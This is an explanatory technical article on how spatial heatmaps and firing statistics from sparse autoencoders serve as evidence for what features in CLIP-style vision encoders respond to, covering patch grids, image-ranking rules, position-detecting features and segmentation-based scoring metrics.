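# Spatial heatmaps and firing statistics as evidence for what a vision-language model feature responds to

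## Features, patches and the claim that a feature means something

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, learn to match images with text. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, turns an image into one vector (a list of numbers) and a caption into another. Its training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Other VLMs, such as LLaVA, answer questions about an image in text. Both kinds need a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors, and the second kind very often uses CLIP's. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP as arguably the default choice for such models.

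Researchers who want to know what a VLM has picked up from an image study these vectors. The individual numbers mean little on their own, so researchers usually rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a set of thousands and give each feature a plain name, such as "hen" or "blue feathers". The name is a guess, and two kinds of evidence support it. A heatmap shows where in an image the feature is active, and firing statistics show how often and how strongly it is active over many images. Both require only running the model on images. How much this evidence can support depends on how the vectors are produced and on what exactly one claims by using the name.

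### From image to patch vectors

Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A ViT cuts the image into equal squares called patches. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so ViT-B/16 (the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches) cuts a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. With 32-pixel patches, the same image gives only 7 × 7 = 49, so any map over the image is coarser.

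A 16 × 16 patch with three colour values per pixel contains 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the patch's starting vector, which also has 768 entries in ViT-B. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's location in the image. The encoder also puts one extra vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The original ViT classified images from the final state of the CLS token alone, so training made the token gather information about the whole image.

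The 197 vectors then go through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention first mixes the vectors with one another, and a small network then processes every vector separately. For the mixing, the layer computes from each vector a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of every patch with the keys of all the others and turns the results into weights:

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √d)

q and k are all the queries and keys stacked into matrices, d is the number of entries in a single query, and softmax makes the weights in each row positive and sum to one. Patch i receives row i of the product Av, which is a weighted average of all the values. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel, and the layer adds their combined output to the patch's existing vector.

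In a ViT, any patch can take in information from any other in the very first layer, whereas an early unit in a convolutional network reads only a small window of pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local early on, and that the average attention distance grows with depth. By the eleventh layer, the vector at the position of a hen's foot may hold information about the hen's head, the straw or the whole scene. A heatmap shows the vector's position but doesn't establish that the information in it came from there, which is a problem for almost every use of heatmaps on transformers.

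In a LLaVA-type VLM, a small learned projection converts the patch vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. The language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the question, and its self-attention then mixes image and text. Image content remains traceable inside the language model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons in a language model that respond to particular image content, and changing their activity can remove a concept from the caption.

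### From neurons to features

Researchers labelled neurons, the individual outputs of a layer, before they labelled features. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they kept the locations where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They named the neuron after the concept whose labelled regions best overlapped those locations, if the overlap was large enough. Among the neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of names written by people. A neuron scored badly if its concept was missing from Broden, however consistently it responded to that concept. In *Multimodal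 Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder and found neurons that respond to the same concept in several forms. The best known fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. According to OpenAI's account of the work, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team found no "San Francisco" neuron. They supposed that the information lay in a direction in the model's activations or in some more complex shape.

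A direction here is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the choice of which directions to inspect matters. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, which loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Single neurons are therefore much better places to look for concepts than random mixtures of them. But many neurons are still poor places to look because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated things.

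Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, based on a tiny network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of the inputs, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement superposition and the false readings interference. Superposition works when features are rare, because rare features seldom coincide and the network can filter out small readings. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular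 directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a 768-number vector could represent many more than 768 features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a point relevant to firing statistics, which is that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this holds outside toy networks.

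If activation vectors really are sums of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing so. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The vector x is the activation that the SAE reads, say the 768 numbers at one patch. The vector c centres the data, W is the encoder matrix, b shifts each feature's threshold, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result z has one entry per feature. In the CLIP autoencoders that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released with *Prisma*, a software toolkit, z has 49,152 entries, 64 for every number in x. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction in the original space, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Feature j is column j of D together with its activation zⱼ, and the feature fires when zⱼ is above zero. Training adjusts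 W, D, b and c to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of all the activations. The researcher picks λ, which sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. The penalty leaves most entries of z at zero.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a blunter method, TopK, on language models. The encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Versions for vision, such as the one in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), apply ReLU and then TopK. The penalty in a ReLU autoencoder pushes every positive activation towards zero, so its mean activations are not comparable with those of a TopK autoencoder. Under TopK, a feature fires only if it ranks among the k strongest at that patch, so a hen feature can fail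 to fire because other features are stronger there. Some features never fire at all. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died in training without countermeasures, and 7 per cent died in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

The loss contains no term for meaning. The hope that features will be interpretable rests on superposition being roughly right, and the results so far are mixed. Joseph and colleagues found that more than 500 features fire at each patch in a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, about one per cent of the dictionary. Comparable autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small have 12 to 74 features firing per token (a word or piece of a word). When Joseph and colleagues used TopK to reduce the number to 64 or 128, they still found polysemantic features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026)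 call the evidence on the interpretability of SAE features inconclusive, and they found that the standard quality scores for vision SAEs do not correlate with one another.

SAE features have largely replaced single neurons as the unit of study. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the usual reason, which is that methods like Network Dissection struggle when a concept is spread over several neurons or one neuron responds to several concepts. Recent work such as *Beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from the SAE features of CLIP and examines what other properties they have.

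### Where the autoencoder is attached

An SAE can read any vector in the model, and the choice determines what evidence it can provide. Many vision SAEs read only one vector for the whole image, typically the CLS token, so they give one activation per feature per image. That is enough to count the images on which a feature fires, but a heatmap requires an SAE that reads one vector per patch. Stevens and colleagues train theirs on randomly sampled patch vectors. PatchSAE, from Lim, Choi and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024), reads all 196 patches and the CLS token together.

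Patch and CLS vectors hold different information, so a patch-level SAE is more than a CLS SAE with locations added. Joseph and colleagues, who released separate SAEs for the CLS token and the patches, found that the CLS token uses more of its features in deeper layers while the patches use fewer. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image. A name checked on CLS activations therefore does not carry over to a patch-level feature with similar top images.

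The SAE can also be placed inside the language model that receives the image. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach, connecting CLIP and two encoders that learn from images alone, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, to the language models Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. A heatmap is possible here too if the projection passes on one vector per patch. By that stage, though, both the image encoder and the language model have mixed information between the patch vectors.

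### What the name "hen" commits one to

People usually name a feature from its reference images, the images on which it fires most strongly. Someone looks at a dozen of them, sees a hen in each, and writes "hen". That name implies four predictions. The feature should fire on the patches where the hen is (location). It should fire on most images that contain a hen (coverage) and on little else (selectivity). It should fire because of the hen, rather than because of straw or chicken wire that tends to appear with hens (cause).

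A feature can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A feature named "hen" that fires only on white hens is selective but has poor coverage. If it fires on every bird, the name is wrong even though the feature covers hens and fires in the correct location. Reference images are weak evidence of selectivity or coverage because they leave out every hen on which the feature did not fire and every image on which it fired weakly. Weak firing can also differ in kind from strong firing, as Goh and colleagues noticed that some CLIP neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations.

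Gao and colleagues describe a text feature with poor coverage. It fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scored highly on a common automatic test. The feature was selective, since it fired only on "stop", but it did not fire on most other uses of the word. Gao and colleagues say that such an explanation has good recall and poor precision. They are grading the explanation as a predictor of the feature, so the explanation's precision corresponds to the feature's coverage, and its recall to the feature's selectivity.

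A feature can just as easily fail to be selective. Stevens and colleagues looked in DINOv2 for a counterpart to a CLIP feature that fires on Brazilian scenes and symbols. They found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, were of lamps. Judging from the Brazilian pictures alone, "Brazil" would have been a fair name for it.

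Heatmaps show where in an image a feature fires. Firing statistics show how many hen images it fires on and how often it fires on other images, provided someone knows which images contain hens. It is harder to establish what causes the feature to fire, because both kinds of evidence record what occurs together, and hens and straw often occur together in photographs. Separating the two requires changing the image, for instance by removing the hen and leaving the straw. Stevens and colleagues also point out that an activation that correlates with a concept need not drive what the model does, and they test for this by altering the feature and comparing the outputs. A feature could respond only to hens, and so be correctly labelled "hen", yet have no effect on the model's answer.

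## How a heatmap is made and read

Drawing a heatmap takes little computation, but it involves several choices that affect what people see and therefore how they name the feature. PatchSAE (Lim et al., ICLR 2025) is a convenient example because it applies a single autoencoder to every patch.

### From photograph to mask

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE on a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder. They trained a ReLU autoencoder with 49,152 features on the patch and CLS vectors from layer 11, the second-to-last layer, using about 2.6 million ImageNet samples. The autoencoder applies the same weights to every vector, so a feature is the same direction at every position in the image.

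For one image and one feature, the autoencoder produces an activation hⱼ at each patch j. The 196 activations form a 14 × 14 grid when arranged by patch position. To draw the heatmap, Lim and colleagues multiply each patch's pixels by its activation. Patches where the feature does not fire turn black, and the others stay visible, with higher activations making them brighter. Lim and colleagues call the result a soft segmentation mask. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to which object, and "soft" means that the mask can take intermediate values.

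On average, about 149 features fire on each vector in this layer, so a single photograph has at least that many heatmaps. Which ones are published depends on how the researchers choose them.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the method with two images of hens that differ in style or background. For each image, they counted the patches on which each feature fired, then chose some interpretable features from the ten with the highest counts. One feature ranked high in both images. Its reference images show hens, and its mask covers the hen in both pictures. Other features were active in only one picture, and their reference images suggested names such as "yellow" and "net".

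Two pictures with different settings are more informative than one, because a feature that responded to the background of one picture would probably not have fired on the hen in the other. But two pictures of hens cannot separate "hen" from "bird" or "feathers", since both contain all three. Because Lim and colleagues chose the features by hand, the case shows that such features exist but does not show how common they are.

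The strongest features on a patch also depend on the layer. Lim and colleagues trained further autoencoders on layers 2, 5 and 8 and compared them on one patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11 the three strongest features concerned the bridge itself. At layers 8 and 5 they concerned its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were harder to interpret.

### Scale, threshold and grid

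Suppose one feature fires on two images. In image A, four patches have an activation of 9.0 and the other 192 have zero. In image B, 60 patches have an activation of 1.0 and the other 136 have zero.

Software can scale the colours within each image, so that the highest activation in that image gets the brightest colour. A's four patches and B's sixty then look equally bright, although the feature fires nine times as strongly in A. If the software instead uses one scale for the whole dataset, with a maximum of 9.0, B's patches appear at 11 per cent of full brightness and are easy to miss. Either scale is defensible, but readers can't compare two heatmaps without knowing which one the software used. *Module saev*, the documentation of a Python package for training SAEs on vision transformers, lists an optional value called "upper" for the function that draws the highlights, which presumably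 sets a shared maximum. The multiplication in PatchSAE also needs some rescaling, because a bright pixel multiplied by 9.0 exceeds what a screen can display.

A threshold changes the shape of the lit region. Some activations above zero are too small to matter, so Lim and colleagues ignore those of 0.2 or less when they count patches. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would leave the lit region in image A unchanged but remove it entirely from image B. Researchers who set the threshold after looking at the picture can mislead themselves, because they can adjust it until the lit region matches the hen.

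The grid is also much coarser than the photograph, with one activation for every 256 pixels. Software can draw the activations as flat squares or interpolate between the centres of the patches. Halfway between a patch at 9.0 and a neighbour at zero, linear interpolation gives 4.5, a value that the autoencoder never produced. Interpolation creates a smooth blob whose edge seems to follow the hen's outline more closely than is possible with 196 activations. If the hen's eye is smaller than a patch, no way of drawing the map can separate the eye from the feathers around it.

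The position of the grid can determine whether a feature fires at all. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe a feature for L-shaped corners in the earliest layer they studied. It fires when the corner lines up well with the patch grid, but not when the grid splits the same corner across several patches. Shifting the photograph by a few pixels could therefore blank the heatmap without changing anything a person would notice.

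### Which images come first

People mostly look at heatmaps on a feature's reference images. To find those images, someone has to turn 196 activations into one score per image, and there are several ways to do it:

maximum = maxⱼ hⱼ

mean = (1/196) Σⱼ hⱼ

count = the number of patches with hⱼ > τ

Here τ is the threshold. Chiaburu and colleagues use the maximum. Lim and colleagues describe their reference images in one place as those with the highest mean, and elsewhere they define an image's activation as the count of patches above 0.2. The saev package ranks by the maximum unless the user chooses the sum over patches or the activation of the CLS token, and the CLS option gives no heatmap. Applied to images A and B, the rules disagree:

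| Rule | Image A (4 patches at 9.0) | Image B (60 patches at 1.0) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Sum | 36 | 60 | B |
| Mean over all 196 patches | 0.18 | 0.31 | B |
| Patches above 0.2 | 4 | 60 | B |
| Patches above 2.0 | 4 | 0 | A |

Suppose the four strong patches in A lie on a hen's head, the sixty weak ones in B lie on a lawn, and the feature behaves this way throughout the dataset. Two people could then label the same feature differently from the same photographs. The one who ranks by the maximum would see a page of hens' heads and write "hen's head", while the one who ranks by the mean would see a page of lawns and write "grass".

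Ranking images by their maximum patch activation favours small things that make the feature fire strongly, but a single stray patch can put an image first. Ranking by the mean activation or the count of active patches favours things that fill the frame, so a hen in the distance ranks low even if the feature fires strongly on it. Ranking by both the maximum and the mean takes almost no extra computation, and when the two lists show different things, neither is enough to name the feature.

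By default, saev records the 128 strongest patches for each feature and displays the distinct images that contain them. If 40 of those patches come from one photograph, saev displays at most 89 distinct images. A feature that fires over large areas can therefore be named from very few photographs.

### What people saw in 6,600 features

Kim and colleagues tested how readable such displays are across whole encoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT classifier trained on labelled images. They annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. For each feature, they looked at the images and single patches that activated it most strongly, along with the images' classes. They sorted the features into eleven categories, including line, colour, texture, object, background, position, "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", and refined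 the annotations in rounds of cross-checking.

In a separate test, the researchers compared features with single neurons. They sampled 640 displays per layer from the two kinds, and raters judged whether each display was interpretable without knowing which kind it showed. They could answer "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). Because the researchers' familiarity with the field might have biased their ratings, they also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours on the task. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

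The early layers scored well only because Kim and colleagues showed individual patches side by side instead of whole images, which most vision studies use. An early feature often fires on only a few of an image's 196 patches, sometimes on just one, so the whole image gives a person very little to go on. Seeing the patches together reveals the corner, line or colour they share. This probably works because early features respond mainly to what lies inside the patch, so the cropped patch contains most of the relevant evidence. Later features draw on more of the image. One in the sixth layer fires on the foreheads of many different animals, and a person couldn't tell from a small patch of fur that it came from a forehead.

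This may partly explain why Lim and colleagues found layer 2 hard to interpret, since their display puts masks over whole reference images. However, the two teams trained different kinds of autoencoder, which confounds the comparison.

A "yes" in the rating test means that a person saw something in common among the strongest examples. Like any judgement from reference images, it gives little information about selectivity or coverage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that manual annotation is subjective and will miss some subtle concepts. They also found features whose strongest patches clearly belonged together but were hard to describe concisely, and a page of patches records such features better than any short name.

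### Features that follow place

Some of the features that Kim and colleagues annotated fire at a fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows there. These are position detectors. To find them automatically, Kim and colleagues computed how often each feature fires at each position p. Call this frequency frₚ, and call the feature's overall frequency fr. With T positions in the grid, the score is:

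I = (1/T) Σₚ [ frₚ log(frₚ / fr) + (1 − frₚ) log((1 − frₚ) / (1 − fr)) ]

This is the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the feature fires. If a feature fires equally often everywhere, every logarithm is zero and so is the score. A feature that always fires along the top row of a 14 × 14 grid and nowhere else scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.05 and report that other reasonable values give similar results, because position detectors score clearly higher than other features. The score favours features that fire often. A feature that fired on a single fixed patch in every image, and never elsewhere, would score only about 0.03.

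In the early layers, position detectors tend to fire on particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers their maps are more diffuse, probably because attention has mixed the positional information. Together the detectors cover the entire grid. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the encoder's position embeddings.

A feature that responds to position can mislead someone who reads heatmaps one at a time. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so a feature that fires on the central patches will light up the hen in most photographs of hens. Averaging the feature's heatmap over many unrelated images exposes the mistake, because the bright area stays in the same place. The average is not conclusive, since some content also has a usual place. A feature for sky would fire mostly in the upper rows, so its average could also have a bright area there. Turning the photographs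 upside down would show whether the feature responds to sky or to the top of the image.

A feature can also respond to a combination of place and content. Kim and colleagues describe one in their ViT that fires on the left side of objects, and one in CLIP that fires on the background at the bottom of the image. The name "background" would fit the second feature's reference images, but the feature does not fire on most of the background patches in them.

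### What a lit region can rule out

Suppose every reference image for a feature shows a dog on a leash, and someone has named the feature "dog". The images alone cannot show whether the feature responds to the dog or the leash, because each image contains both. If the heatmaps consistently light up the leash and leave the dog dark, "leash" is the better guess. Similarly, features in the "background" category fire on everything except the main object, so someone who saw the images without heatmaps might well name them after that object.

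The heatmap shows that the feature doesn't fire on the dog's patches. The dog could still be relevant, because by a late layer the vector at the leash may contain information about the dog.

When the lit region matches a feature's name, it supports several other names equally well. Kim and colleagues traced how their ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the important features responded to green. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6, one for round fruit by layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. A heatmap of any of these could cover the same apple. Kim and colleagues similarly write that input attribution methods, which score parts of the input by their importance to the output, show "where" a model focuses and not "what" it has learned.

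An SAE heatmap has an advantage here because it comes with reference images. If the strongest images included lawns and limes, that would point to green, while oranges would point to round fruit. The reference images help only if the collection contains cases that separate the candidates. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and Kim and colleagues found separate features for graffiti, containers and wheels feeding into their ViT's "freight car" feature. A heatmap can separate the wheels from the other two because they occupy different patches, but reliably separating graffiti from the container wall underneath requires photographs of graffiti on other surfaces and of clean containers.

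For some simple properties, researchers can make their own images to distinguish between possible explanations of a feature's firing. Kim and colleagues suspected that certain early features detect curves, so they drew synthetic images with a curve in each patch and varied its angle and curvature. They recorded each feature's highest activation at every angle. Each curve detector in the second layer of the ViT responded to a specific angle, and together the detectors spanned the range of angles. A heatmap on an ordinary photograph could have shown that one of these features fired along a curved edge, but not that its response depended on the curve's angle.

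## Checking heatmaps against labelled regions

A person can judge by eye whether a heatmap's lit patches are on the hen. If people have already outlined the hen, a program can count how many lit patches fall inside the outline, and can repeat this for thousands of features. Network Dissection did this for single neurons, and researchers now do it for SAE features, mostly using the image datasets ADE20K, COCO-Stuff and PartImageNet. ADE20K and COCO-Stuff label scenes pixel by pixel, with 150 and 171 classes that include both objects (person, car) and surroundings (sky, wall). PartImageNet outlines the parts of objects.

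### Counting patches

The program needs two yes-or-no maps on the same grid, one marking the patches that belong to the object and one marking the patches on which the feature fires. Suppose a hen covers 20 of an image's 196 patches. A feature named "hen" fires on 12 patches, and 10 of those are on the hen. That makes 10 hits, 2 false alarms and 10 misses, and the usual scores are:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 10/12 = 0.83

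recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 10/20 = 0.50

IoU = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 10/22 = 0.45

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 20/32 = 0.63

Precision is the share of the lit region that lies on the hen, and recall is the share of the hen that is lit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the lit region and the hen overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two measures rank features identically on a single image. F1 is the larger number unless the two regions match exactly or don't overlap at all. An IoU of 0.45 in one paper and an F1 of 0.63 in another can therefore describe the same heatmap.

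These scores evaluate the feature as a hen detector, so precision measures its selectivity and recall measures its coverage. None of the four formulas counts the 174 patches without hens where the feature stays at zero. Accuracy counts them and comes to 94 per cent, but a feature that never fired on this image would still get 90 per cent.

All four scores also depend on the threshold for firing. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice by using every threshold. Suppose the five strongest patches in the example are all on the hen:

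| Threshold | Patches counted as lit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Just above zero | 12 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| None | 196 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

One common way to compute the area multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds the results: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.83 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.51. Half of the hen's patches have an activation of exactly zero, so no threshold can separate them from the background, and they add only 0.05 to the total. A map of random activations would score about 0.10, the share of the image that the hen covers. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore a good result for a small object such as a bottle, but no better than chance for a wall that covers 40 per cent of the image.

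The coarse patch grid limits the IoU for small objects, because people draw the outlines at pixel resolution. An object 20 pixels square, centred on the corner where four 16-pixel patches meet, covers 400 pixels. If the feature fires on exactly those four patches, the heatmap covers 1,024 pixels and the IoU is 0.39, the highest that any set of patches can give.

### Features against attention maps

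*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) describes a tool for finding biases in image collections, such as a class of sea turtles photographed mostly on beaches. The tool cuts out the region of an image that a feature's heatmap highlights, so Choi and Lim needed to know how accurate those regions are. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on the patch vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has a 16 × 16 grid. They then matched features to the ADE20K classes by AUPRC on the training images and scored the matched features on 2,000 validation images.

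The average AUPRC over the 150 classes was 0.399, and it barely changed (a standard deviation of 0.002) when Choi and Lim retrained the autoencoder from four random starts. For comparison, they gave two text-generating VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, the name of each class and used the models' attention to the image patches as a heatmap. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.302 and BLIP-2 scored 0.098. The SAE maps closely followed large regions such as a lake. Scores were lower for small objects, which Choi and Lim attribute to the coarse grid, although the map in their bottle example still marked the right place.

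The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat. Labelled training images determined which feature stood for "lake", whereas the attention maps relied only on the word. Attention weights are also a by-product of answering questions and aren't trained to trace outlines. The result is good evidence that SAE heatmaps carry usable information about location, but weaker evidence that a typical feature's heatmap does, since the average included only features chosen to represent a class.

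Choi and Lim also tested whether a feature's mean activation over an image predicts that a concept is present anywhere in it. The average AUPRC was 0.76 and the average F1 was 0.72 across six labelled collections. A language model that read captions from LLaVA-NeXT and decided whether they implied the concept reached an F1 of 0.58. The features did well on objects (0.83) but less well on textures (0.57) and facial emotions (0.55). These figures come from different images than the localisation test, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.399 can't be interpreted precisely. But the whole-image test is more lenient in one important way, because a feature that fires on water can correctly predict that an image contains a duck without firing on the duck.

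### One object, several features

In the hen example, the feature missed half the hen, possibly because the autoencoder has divided the hen among several features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, document this problem on ADE20K. The maps have holes inside the object, and neighbouring patches of one region have different strongest features. They used DINOv2 as the encoder, so the numbers below may not carry over to CLIP, but the argument about the cause doesn't depend on the encoder.

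The SAE loss adds up an error and a sparsity penalty computed separately for each patch, so shuffling an image's patches doesn't change it. Training therefore gives no advantage to a feature that covers a whole lawn over five features that each cover scattered bits of it. Real patch vectors, however, do depend on their neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predict its vector better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

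They measure the damage with a score called concept F1. For each class, they take the images that contain it, compare every feature's firing with the class outline over all the patches, and keep the best feature's F1. They then average over classes. A low score could arise because the encoder's vectors don't distinguish the class, so they also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels to find the class in the same patch vectors. If the best "hen" feature has an F1 of 0.50 and the probe has 0.80, the normalised score is 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent. The normalised average includes only classes on which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6.

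An ordinary TopK autoencoder with 3,072 features, 16 of them firing per patch, reached 57.5 per cent. Allowing more features per patch improved the reconstruction but worsened the match. With 8 per patch, the autoencoder explained 61 per cent of the variance in the vectors and scored 58.0, while with 256 it explained 91 per cent and scored 48.0. Choosing an autoencoder for its low reconstruction error may well produce heatmaps that fit objects less closely.

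Mencattini and colleagues propose a remedy, Spatial-SAE, which has one group of features meant to agree between neighbouring patches and another for local detail. The normalised score of the TopK version rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent, while the explained variance fell from 70 to 52 per cent. In the final design, the first group's activation at a patch is computed only from the surrounding patches, so a lit patch in the heatmap means that there is hen nearby, not necessarily in the patch itself. In a simpler version that reads each patch directly, adding the spatial terms to the loss still raised the score by a median of 6.5 points, and switching to the neighbours added about 2 more. Much of the fragmentation therefore seems to come from how people train autoencoders rather than how the encoder stores objects.

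Another option is to leave the autoencoder unchanged and let several features share one label. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for autoencoders that read one vector per image. There is no heatmap, and they count images where the other studies count patches, but the formulas are the same. Their example is "striped belly", which an autoencoder might split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies.

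Their procedure first picks the feature that best matches the label. It then removes the cases this feature covers and picks the feature that best matches the rest. It repeats these steps until F1 stops improving or the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main tests. The group counts as firing when any member fires. On the hen patches, the first feature has 10 hits and 2 false alarms. If a second feature fires on 7 of the 10 missed patches and on 1 new patch outside the hen, the pair has 17 hits, 3 false alarms and 3 misses, and F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.85.

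Klotz and colleagues compared groups of features with the best single feature on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, and on COCO, which has everyday scenes with labelled objects. The groups did better for all four types of autoencoder they trained on CLIP vectors. On the bird attributes, the groups still did much worse than a linear probe, so fragmentation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

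### The best match among thousands

Every score so far is for the feature that best matched a label. With enough features, some will match by luck. Suppose 5 of 100 images contain a hen, and an autoencoder has 49,152 features that each fire on 5 of the 100 images at random. The average feature has an F1 of 0.05. But the chance that a given feature fires on at least 3 of the 5 hen images is about 0.0006, so about 29 features will have an F1 of 0.6 or more. Any of them would look like a decent hen feature, but on a fresh set of images their F1 would fall to about 0.05.

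The remedy is to choose the feature on some images and score it on others, as Choi and Lim did. Mencattini and colleagues' concept F1 instead selects the best feature on the same images used to compute the score. This hardly affects their comparison between autoencoders of equal size, because both have the same number of features to choose from, but it makes the absolute values somewhat too high. Chance inflates the score most for rare classes. Counting patches instead of images helps less than expected, because patches showing the same hen are not independent observations.

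Concept F1 also leaves out images without the class, so it doesn't penalize a feature for firing on them. Suppose the hen feature fires on 12 patches in each of nine further images that contain no hen. Concept F1 remains 0.63, but over all ten images, precision falls to 0.08 and F1 to 0.14. A feature for birds in general could therefore have a high Concept F1 for "hen".

Klotz and colleagues estimated how much of a matching score is due to chance by running their matching on an autoencoder with random weights. Its scores rose as the dictionary grew, so they subtract this baseline from every result. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 features. PatchSAE has twelve times as many, which leaves more room for chance matches.

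How much the rules of selection matter is visible in Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, whose "concept foundation model" replaces CLIP's patch vectors with 8,192 SAE features, about 12 active per patch. They score the features against outlined regions in three ways:

- Locality takes each outlined region in each image, finds the highest IoU that any feature reaches there, and averages the results.
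- Consistency requires one feature per label. It averages that feature's IoU over the images in which both the feature and the label are present, and keeps the best feature for each label.
- Impurity is the entropy of a feature's activation across the labels in an image, including the background. If five sixths of the activation falls on the hen and one sixth on straw, the entropy is 0.45 with natural logarithms. If all of it falls on the hen, the entropy is zero.

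| CFM's score | PartImageNet | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Locality (higher is better) | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Impurity (lower is better) | 0.333 | 0.539 |

Wittenmayer and colleagues report that CFM beats PatchSAE and SALF-CBM, a method with a predefined list of local concepts, on all three measures, and most clearly on locality. Locality is the easiest to misread, because the best-scoring feature can differ from one photograph to the next. A score of 44.3 therefore does not mean that the heatmaps of a single "dog's head" feature overlap dogs' heads by 44 per cent. Consistency comes much closer to measuring that, and its score is 15.3. Some of the difference between the two scores is luck, and some is probably real, for instance because there are separate features for the heads of different breeds. Consistency still leaves out images in which the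 feature fails to fire, so it provides little information about coverage across photographs.

CFM also smooths CLIP's patch vectors before passing them to the autoencoder, averaging each patch's vector with those of patches that have similar features in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. This smoothing should fill holes in the maps. The better locality is useful for getting clean regions, but it applies to the smoothed vectors, and a feature trained on CLIP's original vectors could have a much patchier map.

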